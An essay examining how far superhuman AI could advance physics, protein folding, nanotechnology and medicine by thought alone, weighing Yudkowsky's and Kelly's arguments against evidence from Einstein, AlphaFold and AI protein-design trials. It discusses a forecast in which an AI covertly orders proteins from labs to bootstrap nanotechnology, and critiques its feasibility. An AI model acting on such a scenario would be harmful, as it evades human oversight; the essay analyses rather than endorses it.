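People get this much evidence all the time. Before a stranger introduces himself as Mark Xu, the odds against that being his name are about a million to one. Afterwards, most people would bet on it at 20 to one in favour. Xu calculates that hearing the name supplied about 24 bits of evidence. An uncompressed colour frame from a cheap webcam, 640 pixels by 480, holds more than seven million bits. If every bit were useful evidence, three frames would provide far more than anyone needs to identify the correct law of gravity.

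The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs a higher probability at the start, and adjusts the probabilities after each observation. No real computer could do this, but Yudkowsky argues that physicists are nowhere near the ideal. He says that people who hear there is a limit to what one can learn from finite evidence tend to assume, without reason, that the limit is close to what they can do themselves.

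He also named two restrictions that matter for the apple. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

### Many laws fit the same frames

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that an AI would learn a lot from the first few frames. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple it could work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. Returns then diminish fast, because frame 2,001 of a steady fall contains almost no information that wasn't in the first 2,000. More pixels don't help either if they record the wrong thing. For example, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on collects no more useful information than a toy camera.

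Several laws would explain the fall equally well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could have a hidden property like electric charge. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against it. To keep the theory, the AI would have to assume an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. That assumption is true, but a preference for simple theories counts against it.

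The apples do attract each other, but too weakly for a camera to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. titotal's figure is more than ten times smaller because of a mistake about the apples' mass, but the argument still holds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple does. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798, he used heavy lead weights and a very sensitive balance, and shut the apparatus away from draughts, and nobody could get his result from footage of something else.

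### The relativistic part of a one-metre fall

The difference between Newton's prediction and Einstein's is smaller still. In general relativity, time runs slightly slower nearer the ground, and *The Apple Falls the Slowest from the Tree* explains that near the Earth this difference in the rate of time is what makes an apple fall. Over a height *h* the rate differs by a fraction *gh*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *c* is the speed of light. Relativity changes the distance the apple has fallen by roughly the same fraction, so the change in distance is about

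*gh*²/*c*² = 9.8 × 1² / (9 × 10^16) ≈ 10^−16 metres

for a fall of one metre. That is much less than the width of a proton.

If the camera spreads the metre over 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre. Good software can locate an edge to about a hundredth of a pixel, or 10^−5 metres, which is a hundred billion times too coarse. Averaging many frames helps, but precision improves only with the square root of their number, so the AI would need roughly 10^22 frames to distinguish the correction from the noise. At 30 frames a second, filming them would take more than 700 times the age of the universe.

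So the seven million bits in a frame include practically no information about whether Newton or Einstein was right, and Yudkowsky's own restriction on uncorrelated bits applies to them. The frames leave the relative odds of the two theories where they were before the apple fell, so the AI would still favor whichever one it thought likelier at the start.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would give relativity a decent probability. The weaker claim may well be true. But a reasoner that goes through every short program would come upon relativity even if it had never seen an apple, so the frames would have contributed very little. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced them. titotal's post also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals only near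 the end that both are computer graphics whose code includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor relativity.

titotal allows that no real AI would have so little to go on. A real one would have read all of published physics, which puts it in a position more like Einstein's than the webcam's.

### What Einstein had by 1911

Yudkowsky had made a better argument the day before, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). Einstein had hardly any observations that conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, but he knew the other laws of physics. He inferred from them what kind of law nature seems to have, then looked for a law of gravity of that kind. Yudkowsky calls this data-driven reasoning and says Einstein used old data more effectively than anyone else had.

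Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, which led to special relativity in 1905. Two years later he extended it to acceleration. A person in free fall feels no weight, and a person in a closed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. This equivalence principle explained why the mass that makes an object hard to push is always equal to the mass that makes it heavy, which Newton's theory treats as a coincidence.

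By 1911, Einstein had special relativity, the equivalence principle and one unexplained observation, which was that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, but Einstein did not yet know he would need it.

Few people saw the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit as a reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 they had found Neptune by the same reasoning, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But for Mercury, their preference for familiar explanations led them to the wrong answer.

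### What thought added

In 1911 Einstein calculated from the equivalence principle that the Sun should bend passing starlight by a little over 0.8 arcseconds. The right answer is about 1.75. An expedition went to Crimea in 1914 to measure the bending during an eclipse, but got no result because the First World War broke out. Einstein had by then learned Riemann's geometry with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, and in November 1915 he completed general relativity, which gave the larger figure. He had corrected a factor-of-two error without any measurement of the bending. The theory also gave the 43 arcseconds for Mercury, without any adjustment to make it fit.

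Yudkowsky slightly understates how much observation helped Einstein. He writes that Einstein made no mistakes that would have needed further evidence to correct, and that, as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used Mercury only at the end. But Einstein and Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's orbit in 1913 with an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. In a letter of November 1915, Einstein listed this failure among his reasons for giving that version up. So an observation did help him abandon it, but Urbain Le Verrier had published that observation in 1859, and Einstein didn't need a new experiment.

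General relativity is the best example in physics for Kelly's critics. Einstein took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the finished theory, and he spent nearly all of that time thinking. A mind a million times faster could have done the same work in about four minutes.

It is one example, however, and Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember those who reasoned correctly from the least evidence and forget the many whose armchair reasoning failed. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years trying to unite gravity and electromagnetism by similar methods, without success.

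### Why physicists wanted an eclipse

The theory still needed a test it could fail. Einstein had known the figure for Mercury all along, and a theorist who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing. But nobody yet knew how much the Sun bent starlight. Einstein predicted 1.75 arcseconds, a calculation from Newton's theory suggests about 0.87, and there might have been no bending at all. Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleagues photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919, and their results favoured Einstein's prediction.

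Einstein was so sure of relativity that, when asked what he would have done if the test had failed, he said he would have felt sorry for God. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was justified, because to pick the right theory out of so many possible ones, Einstein must already have had most of the evidence he needed to be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky also writes that the 1919 measurement was too imprecise to settle the matter and favoured relativity by luck. That is too harsh, since a 1979 remeasurement of the surviving plates from Brazil came close to Einstein's value. Later observations with better instruments have confirmed the bending of starlight many times.

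Einstein had been convinced by his own reasoning, but other physicists were convinced by the eclipse, which could not be hurried. A total solar eclipse happens somewhere on Earth about every eighteen months, and this test also needed clear skies and bright stars near the Sun. An AI that finished the theory in four minutes would have had to wait as long as Eddington for the next suitable eclipse.

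### An AI that knows nothing after 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans (The News International's *New AGI benchmark*). Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar too high for human-level intelligence, because hardly any human could pass it (NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Hassabis also said at the summit that asking the right question is what separates great scientists from good ones (Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026)). He expected AGI in five to eight years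 then. By October he expected it in two to three (Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026)).

The cut-off year matters a good deal. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and his first figure for the bending of starlight in 1911, so the training data of an AI trained on everything up to 1911 would include his central idea. The AI would still have to find the right geometry and the equations. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a harder version with a cut-off at 1901, in which the AI has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers.

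Zahavy (2026), a colleague of Hassabis's at DeepMind, doubts in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could pass the harder kind of test. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and he concedes that a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it could not have found those assumptions, because a model learns by correcting its errors, and in 1911 Newton's theory made almost none. A model would have accounted for the remaining errors by adding the planet Vulcan, as astronomers did.

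Zahavy wrote this in January 2026, before AI proved any of the year's famous theorems. Some of those proofs used tools that nobody had connected with the problems, so models can make larger leaps than he allowed for, at least in mathematics. The proofs did not require the models to choose new axioms about the physical world, so his central claim remains open.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on several groups that have trained models only on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on writing from before 1900. He then gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop this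 idea, and most of its answers only imitated the physics writing of the period.

Hla's model is small by current standards. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its base version was trained on 22 billion tokens of text. Leading models are trained on many trillions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several other historical models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters.

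That one is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on text from before 1931. Their paper, *Introducing talkie*, suggests that such models might help to answer Hassabis's question about 1911. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard, because old books come with later prefaces and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, reports that talkie learned about the Second World War and the United Nations despite a filter. Later ideas could also get in through a modern Claude model that graded talkie's answers in training. Poor scans are another problem. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions did only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power.

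These failures are therefore weak evidence about what a strong AI could have done in 1911. Researchers may not be able to run Hassabis's test properly with today's methods, because people had not written enough by 1911 to train a model as capable as the current ones.

### Good predictions from wrong laws

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model an easier problem with plenty of data. As 张 recounts, they showed it many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but instead of Newton's law it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

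A much simpler program than Mullainathan's model had already done better with much less data. In 2009, researchers at Cornell University gave the program the movements of a swinging pendulum, and it recovered Newton's second law, according to BBC Science Focus. It searched for short equations, so it favored simplicity from the start, as Solomonoff's ideal reasoner does. Mullainathan's model favored simplicity too weakly or not at all, and a great many complicated rules can fit the same orbits.

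BBC Science Focus adds that a program could find *E* = *mc*² only from data in which objects visibly follow special relativity. This was also titotal's objection to the apple example. A preference for simple laws reduces the evidence a thinker needs, but some of that evidence must still be relevant to the question.

### Whether particle physicists need a collider

Kelly said that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particle physics without a collider. The history of the Higgs boson partly supports him. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964 and worked out much about how it should behave, but their theory did not predict its mass. Physicists found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, which had taken about a decade to build.

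Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, is a harder case. Theorists already have several candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Science 2.0 points out that there is no experimental evidence to choose between them, and an AI might only add another. Quantum gravity's effects should become strong at energies around 10^15 times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches, so a slightly bigger collider would not settle which theory is right. A cleverer theorist might find a consequence that existing instruments can test, but nobody knows whether one exists.

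Still, physicists can learn new things about the theories they already have. They describe particle collisions with quantities called amplitudes, which give the probability of each outcome. In February 2026, a group of physicists and an OpenAI model published a result about one such amplitude, which they found without any new collision data. The people chose the problem, and the model found a simple formula behind some very complicated expressions. Anthropic (2026) judged that the paper would have been interesting even without the formula, since its main result was that the amplitude is not zero. But the formula helps with further work, and the group has already used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

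### What chaos puts out of reach

Even a complete set of laws would not let an AI predict everything. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling, so the length of a useful forecast is

*doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)*

Extending a weather forecast by the time it takes errors to double requires one more bit of precision in every starting measurement. If errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only twenty days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere because errors in small eddies grow much faster, and meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Thinking can improve the forecasting model, but it cannot supply precision missing from the measurements.

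In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes another limit, computational irreducibility, which would remain even if the measurements were perfect. In his account, the only way to find the outcome for many systems is to apply the rules one step at a time. More computing power speeds up this process, but no one can skip steps by having more insight.

Neither limit prevents an AI from discovering the laws themselves, or from predicting averages such as next summer's typical temperature. An AI that can act also needs long forecasts less, because it can respond to events as they happen, just as a pilot corrects for gusts of wind without predicting each one.

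### AI in physics today

Some theorists already feel they are racing AI. The Bengali science magazine Bigganchinta reports that the astrophysicist Janna Levin is hurrying to publish a solution to a problem before an AI finds it, and that she refuses to discuss the problem in case someone types a few words of it into a chatbot.

On well-defined problems her worry is reasonable. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 contained a real physics error (The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*). The others were marked wrong because of faults in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. One leading model had scored about 32 per cent on a test called CritPt. After the researchers removed the faulty problems, it solved 94.4 per cent of the remaining 54 within four attempts. The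 two scores cover different sets of problems, so they don't measure an improvement, but the first was clearly far too low. An OpenAI model also solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and when it disagreed with the experts, they sometimes found mistakes in their own solutions (Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*).

John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, says that interesting physics starts when people come across something confusing and build a model to explain it. He says it is not yet clear whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. In one trial, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude pick a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models had a draft within hours, but people then spent weeks checking the calculations.

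AI has also started to run experiments. Logan Wright at Yale builds equipment in which a computer controls every input and records every output, then lets an AI model operate it. In one experiment, Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at a rubidium atom and collects the data, and Wright's team can send it suggestions. It does in a night what would take a person a week. This is possible because the atom responds to a pulse in far less than a thousandth of a second, so a person would spend nearly all of that week setting up pulses. Wright expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that no human understands.

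## Protein folding and the nanotechnology scenario

Proteins obey laws that physicists worked out in the 1920s, so an AI can predict how they behave without discovering new physics. But applying those laws to molecules of several thousand atoms takes an enormous amount of calculation. The forecast that Kelly attacked in 2008 assumed that a superhuman AI could overcome this difficulty within hours.

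In the forecast, which Kelly quotes on The Technium, the AI uses the internet's spare computing power to solve the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. It then e-mails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make short proteins, and two days later the proteins arrive by FedEx. When someone mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machines with parts the size of molecules).

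By 2026, AI systems could predict the shapes of most single proteins and design new ones in a day or two, and commercial laboratories made and tested the designs to order. None of this required the internet's spare computing power, but nobody has built anything like the device in the nanotechnology scenario.

### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Most chains fold by themselves into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that lets muscles store and release oxygen. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

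In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10^17 times the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

Experimenters avoid the problem by measuring the shape. Usually they grow a crystal of the protein and analyse how it scatters X-rays. Determining the structure of a single protein takes months to years, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

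### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper and colleagues built AlphaFold 2 at Google DeepMind. It learned from examples of folded proteins and does not simulate the forces that fold them. Its inputs are a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other species and, where they exist, the measured shapes of a few relatives.

The related sequences are useful because they are the results of millions of years of mutation and selection. Suppose that two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which is a clue that they are close in space even if they are far apart along the chain. DeepMind's largest collection held 2.2 billion sequences, including many from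 organisms in soil and seawater.

The network uses two tables, one listing the related sequences and the other with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. Over 48 layers, it uses each table to update the other. It also compares the pairs in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and turns each one until they form a shape. The network then runs again with this result as an extra input. It also estimates how reliable each part of the final shape is.

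DeepMind trained the network on shapes released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. It then had the network predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, and trained a new version on both the measured shapes and the most confident predictions. A training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Once trained, the network could predict the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics chip.

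### A test with hidden answers

Since 1994, researchers have compared their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind (2020) reported that AlphaFold 2's median score was 87 out of 100 even on the hardest proteins.

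By CASP16, the 2024 structure prediction contest, predicting the fold of a single domain (a compact unit of a protein) was nearly a solved problem, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Predicting the structures of proteins that work in groups was much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 per cent of those targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each team got only about a quarter of these right. Many proteins also change shape as they work. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports reasonably accurate models of both shapes for only five targets from ten sets.

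The organisers presented the results of the 2026 contest at a conference that began on 30 November. Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes of antibodies and their targets. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. A team can win a category without solving it, and Xinhua gave rankings but no error figures.

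Predicted protein shapes now far outnumber measured ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released 1.1 billion predicted shapes. Google DeepMind and its partners have also added almost two million predicted protein complexes to the AlphaFold database, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports.

### Fifty years of measurements

The people Kelly criticised can reasonably count AlphaFold as a success. They said that an AI would solve protein folding by computation, and twelve years after his essay an AI largely did, although its general abilities were nowhere near superhuman. It ran no experiments, and each good prediction can save months of laboratory work. Kelly had written that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it, but AlphaFold did something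 similar for one part of that problem.

But experimenters had spent decades collecting the data it was trained on. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 13 protein structures in 1976. The whole archive reached 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. It held 250,441 in March 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026).

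RCSB PDB's *Impact* assumes an average cost of $100,000 to measure each structure again, so today's archive would cost about $25 billion to replace. A 2017 analysis, shortly before AlphaFold's cut-off date, put the replacement cost at $12 billion. Renting the chips for one of AlphaFold's training runs would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Data still limit what the programs can do. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), general-purpose coding agents predicted protein shapes reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych et al., 2025) lists two promising trends, an expected increase in training data and the combination of deep learning with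 physics.

Five drug companies improved the open model OpenFold3 by training it on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins attached to possible drugs and other small molecules, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports. The extra training raised the share of 1,056 test structures that the model predicted with high accuracy from about a third to more than half. One participant estimated that the public archive may hold only about 10,000 structures with drug-like molecules.

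A better thinker might have needed far fewer measurements than AlphaFold used. When the OpenFold project retrained AlphaFold 2's network on samples of the data, about 10,000 protein chains gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. The archive held that many structures by 1999, but they were less varied than a sample from 2018, and most of the related sequences were not yet available. The researchers also started with a network design that DeepMind had developed using the full archive.

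In principle, an AI could work out how a protein folds without examples, by calculating the forces between its atoms. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, simulated the folding of twelve small proteins this way on a supercomputer built for the purpose. But the proteins had at most 80 amino acids and folded unusually fast, and people had tuned the formulas for the forces against laboratory measurements.

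AlphaFold's history is therefore good evidence for the moderate claim. Once people had measured enough proteins, a better prediction method made many further measurements unnecessary.

### Designing new proteins

The forecast was about artificial proteins, which are easier than natural ones in one respect. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, argued in 1981 that a designer only needs to find some proteins that fold predictably, rather than predict how every protein folds.

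Many current projects design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. One kind of program starts with a random cloud of points and removes the noise step by step until a plausible backbone remains, much as image generators make pictures. Another program then chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with an arbitrary sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict how the protein would sit against the target, changes the sequence to improve the predicted fit, and repeats this many times. With either method, designers use prediction programs to score the candidates and send the best ones to a laboratory.

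The laboratory measures how tightly each design binds. If the design is present at concentration *c*, the share of target molecules that it occupies is

*c* / (*c* + *K*)

where *K* is the dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the targets are occupied. A smaller *K* means tighter binding, and good binders often have a *K* of a few nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre).

Early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. BindCraft's success rate was 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target. *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which tested more than a million designs against 127 targets. The team's own method produced binders for 86 of the targets.

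In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested whether an AI could also do the designer's job. People chose the targets and wrote 16,000 words of general instructions. Two Claude models then researched each target, chose where the designs should bind, installed open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs within 24 to 48 hours. The computing budget was $10,000 when a model worked on one target and $50,000 when it worked on fourteen at once. Two outside companies made and tested every design. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 bound to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49 per cent bound.

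Two smaller projects followed in the autumn. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a search for proteins that bind GM2A, which is involved in a rare inherited disease. None of the 30 designs in an earlier attempt had bound GM2A. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports tests on PD-L1, a common target of cancer drugs, and on a receptor called IFNAR2.

| Project | Targets | Designs tested | Bound | Share |
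|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didi and colleagues, March 2026 | 75 | 25,707 | 630 | 2.5% |
| Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026 | 15 | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, October 2026 | GM2A | 89 | 6 | 7% |
| *ProteoCraft*, November 2026 | PD-L1 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| *ProteoCraft*, November 2026 | IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the projects used different targets, tests and definitions of success. The row for Didi and colleagues covers only targets for which at least one method in their comparison succeeded, and counts only designs that bound their own target and no other. In a separate test against a single target, 63.5 per cent of their designs bound to it.

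Success depends heavily on the target. Claude succeeded with 72 of 90 designs for an immune receptor called TREM2 but with none of 90 for a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose, even though others had already designed binders for that protein. The computer scores did little to predict this difference. Claude's three worst targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70, while two much more successful ones scored 0.72. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only laboratory tests can show which targets a project has succeeded on. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* likewise found that most designs fail in the laboratory and that current scores don't reliably identify the ones that will work.

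### How many rounds remain

One round of laboratory tests is now enough to find a binder for many well-studied targets, but harder tasks can take several. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed short strands of DNA to bind myoglobin and learned from each round of tests. Of the new designs, 10 per cent bound in the first round, 4 per cent in the second and 34 per cent in the third. The rate fell in the second round because extra tests had exposed strands that stuck to the test material instead of the protein. None of the twelve prediction scores the researchers tried could have replaced the laboratory tests. However, the programs for predicting protein binding are better than those for DNA.

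Ordering proteins by e-mail, as the forecast described, is now an ordinary service. In Shanehsazzadeh's trial, people placed the orders with two companies, one that made the proteins in a cell-free system and one that made them in human cells. Some teams get from a finished design to a laboratory result in under two weeks, which is fast but several times longer than the two days in the forecast.

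The forecast also leaves no time for a failed attempt. If the device needs twelve different proteins, one from each laboratory, and each has a 27 per cent chance of working, the chance that all twelve work is 0.27^12, or about one in seven million. At ProteoCraft's 83 per cent, it would be about one in ten.

An AI could order 30 versions of each protein instead. If the chance of getting at least one good version is 14 in 15, as it was for Claude's targets, the chance of getting all twelve parts is (14/15)^12, or about 44 per cent. But someone would have to test the versions before mixing the good ones, so the job would take at least two rounds.

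A working part also has to do more than bind. Shanehsazzadeh did not test whether any of Claude's designs changed what their targets do. Didi and colleagues did test this for one target, and their binders blocked, in cells, a signal involved in muscle wasting. A drug would still need years of trials in animals and people.

### The case for molecular machines

The device in the forecast belongs to a tradition that Drexler started. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he proposed tiny self-replicating robots called assemblers, which would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in position (Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*). This process, known as mechanosynthesis, would place each molecule exactly where it should react, instead of letting molecules collide at random as chemists normally do.

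The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that such machines are possible because living cells already contain similar ones. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes can make an enormous variety of proteins from genetic instructions. Algae are solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day.

According to the website, engineers could do better than evolution. The forces that hold a folded protein together are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Evolution also works by small changes that each have to be useful immediately, but an arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete. An engineer could plan the whole arm in advance. The first tools would be proteins made by ribosomes. Proteins can assemble other materials, as they do in bone and wood, so these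 tools could build harder tools, which could build even better ones.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) supports the idea with detailed calculations and includes a design for a gear of about 3,500 atoms. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume, enough for a person to hold their breath for four hours. According to the website, this exact design might not work, and building one would be much harder than describing it.

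### Objections from chemistry and physics

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known objections to molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001 and in an exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that a reacting atom interacts with the atoms around it, so an assembler would have to control all of them at once, and there isn't enough room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom they were holding might stick to them.

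Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He had identified the hardest part of the plan, which is to get from soft protein machines that work in water to hard machines that can work without it, though he had not proved that assemblers were impossible.

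Heat is one reason this is difficult. Everything at room temperature vibrates, and the tip of a tiny arm typically strays from its intended position by

√(*kT* / *s*)

where *kT* is the thermal energy, about 4 × 10^−21 joules, and *s* is the arm's stiffness. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would stray by about 0.2 ångströms, which is small compared with the 1.5 ångströms between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer would stray by 2 ångströms, more than the distance between the atoms. Ribosomes cope because the molecules they join fit together in only certain ways. Protein tools would need a similar trick to place single carbon atoms.

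The physicist Richard Jones describes other problems that machines would face inside the body in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. Proteins in the body stick to foreign surfaces. Polymer coatings prevent this fairly well in a test tube but much less well in the body, and nobody fully understands why. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle proposed sealing the gears inside a housing, but Jones replied that the housing would need openings that let the right molecules through and perfectly excluded everything else.

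### What simulations cannot yet settle

Researchers can place single atoms. In 2003 a team at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, at about −195°C. A computer can also use quantum mechanics to check whether one such step should work. But no computer can simulate every atom of an assembler through the huge number of steps the assembler would need to build a copy of itself.

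Over that many steps, even rare mistakes matter. If a machine places *N* atoms and misplaces each with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a million atoms, roughly the number in the motor that turns a bacterium's tail, an error rate of one in a million gives a 37 per cent chance of a perfect copy. At one error in 100,000, the chance is about one in 22,000. A good design could tolerate or correct some errors, but nobody knows what the error rate would be.

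Nanotechnology has developed more slowly than its supporters expected. An endorsement in the 2007 edition of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described a clear path to building large objects cheaply from molecular parts over "the next couple of decades". Nearly two decades later, no molecular assembler exists. The physicist Paul McEuen describes the nanoscale machines that people build now, some with methods similar to those used to make computer chips and others from biological parts. These machines can move and sense their surroundings, but they are not general-purpose factories.

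The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still calls the problem "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and describes testing as unlikely to take very long. It presents this as a best guess and does not estimate the number of rounds. Progress in protein design partly supports the guess, since better methods cut the number of designs that people had to test from tens of thousands to a few dozen. But those methods were trained on data from the Protein Data Bank, and no comparable archive exists for assemblers. A superhuman AI could make a lot of progress using known physics, but it would itself have to collect the first measurements of a working assembler.

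## Curing cancer and ageing

Cancer and ageing are Kelly's main examples, and they suit his argument better than protein folding does. AlphaFold learned from an archive of measured protein shapes. The AI news site Transformer pointed out in August 2026 that nothing similar exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases. A cure also has to work in living people, who can take years to fall ill, recover or die.

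### Why Kelly expected medicine to be slow

Kelly wrote that nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. A typical human cell in a dish takes about a day to divide, a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and some tumours grow for a decade before a doctor finds them. To learn what a drug does over one of these periods, researchers have to wait that long.

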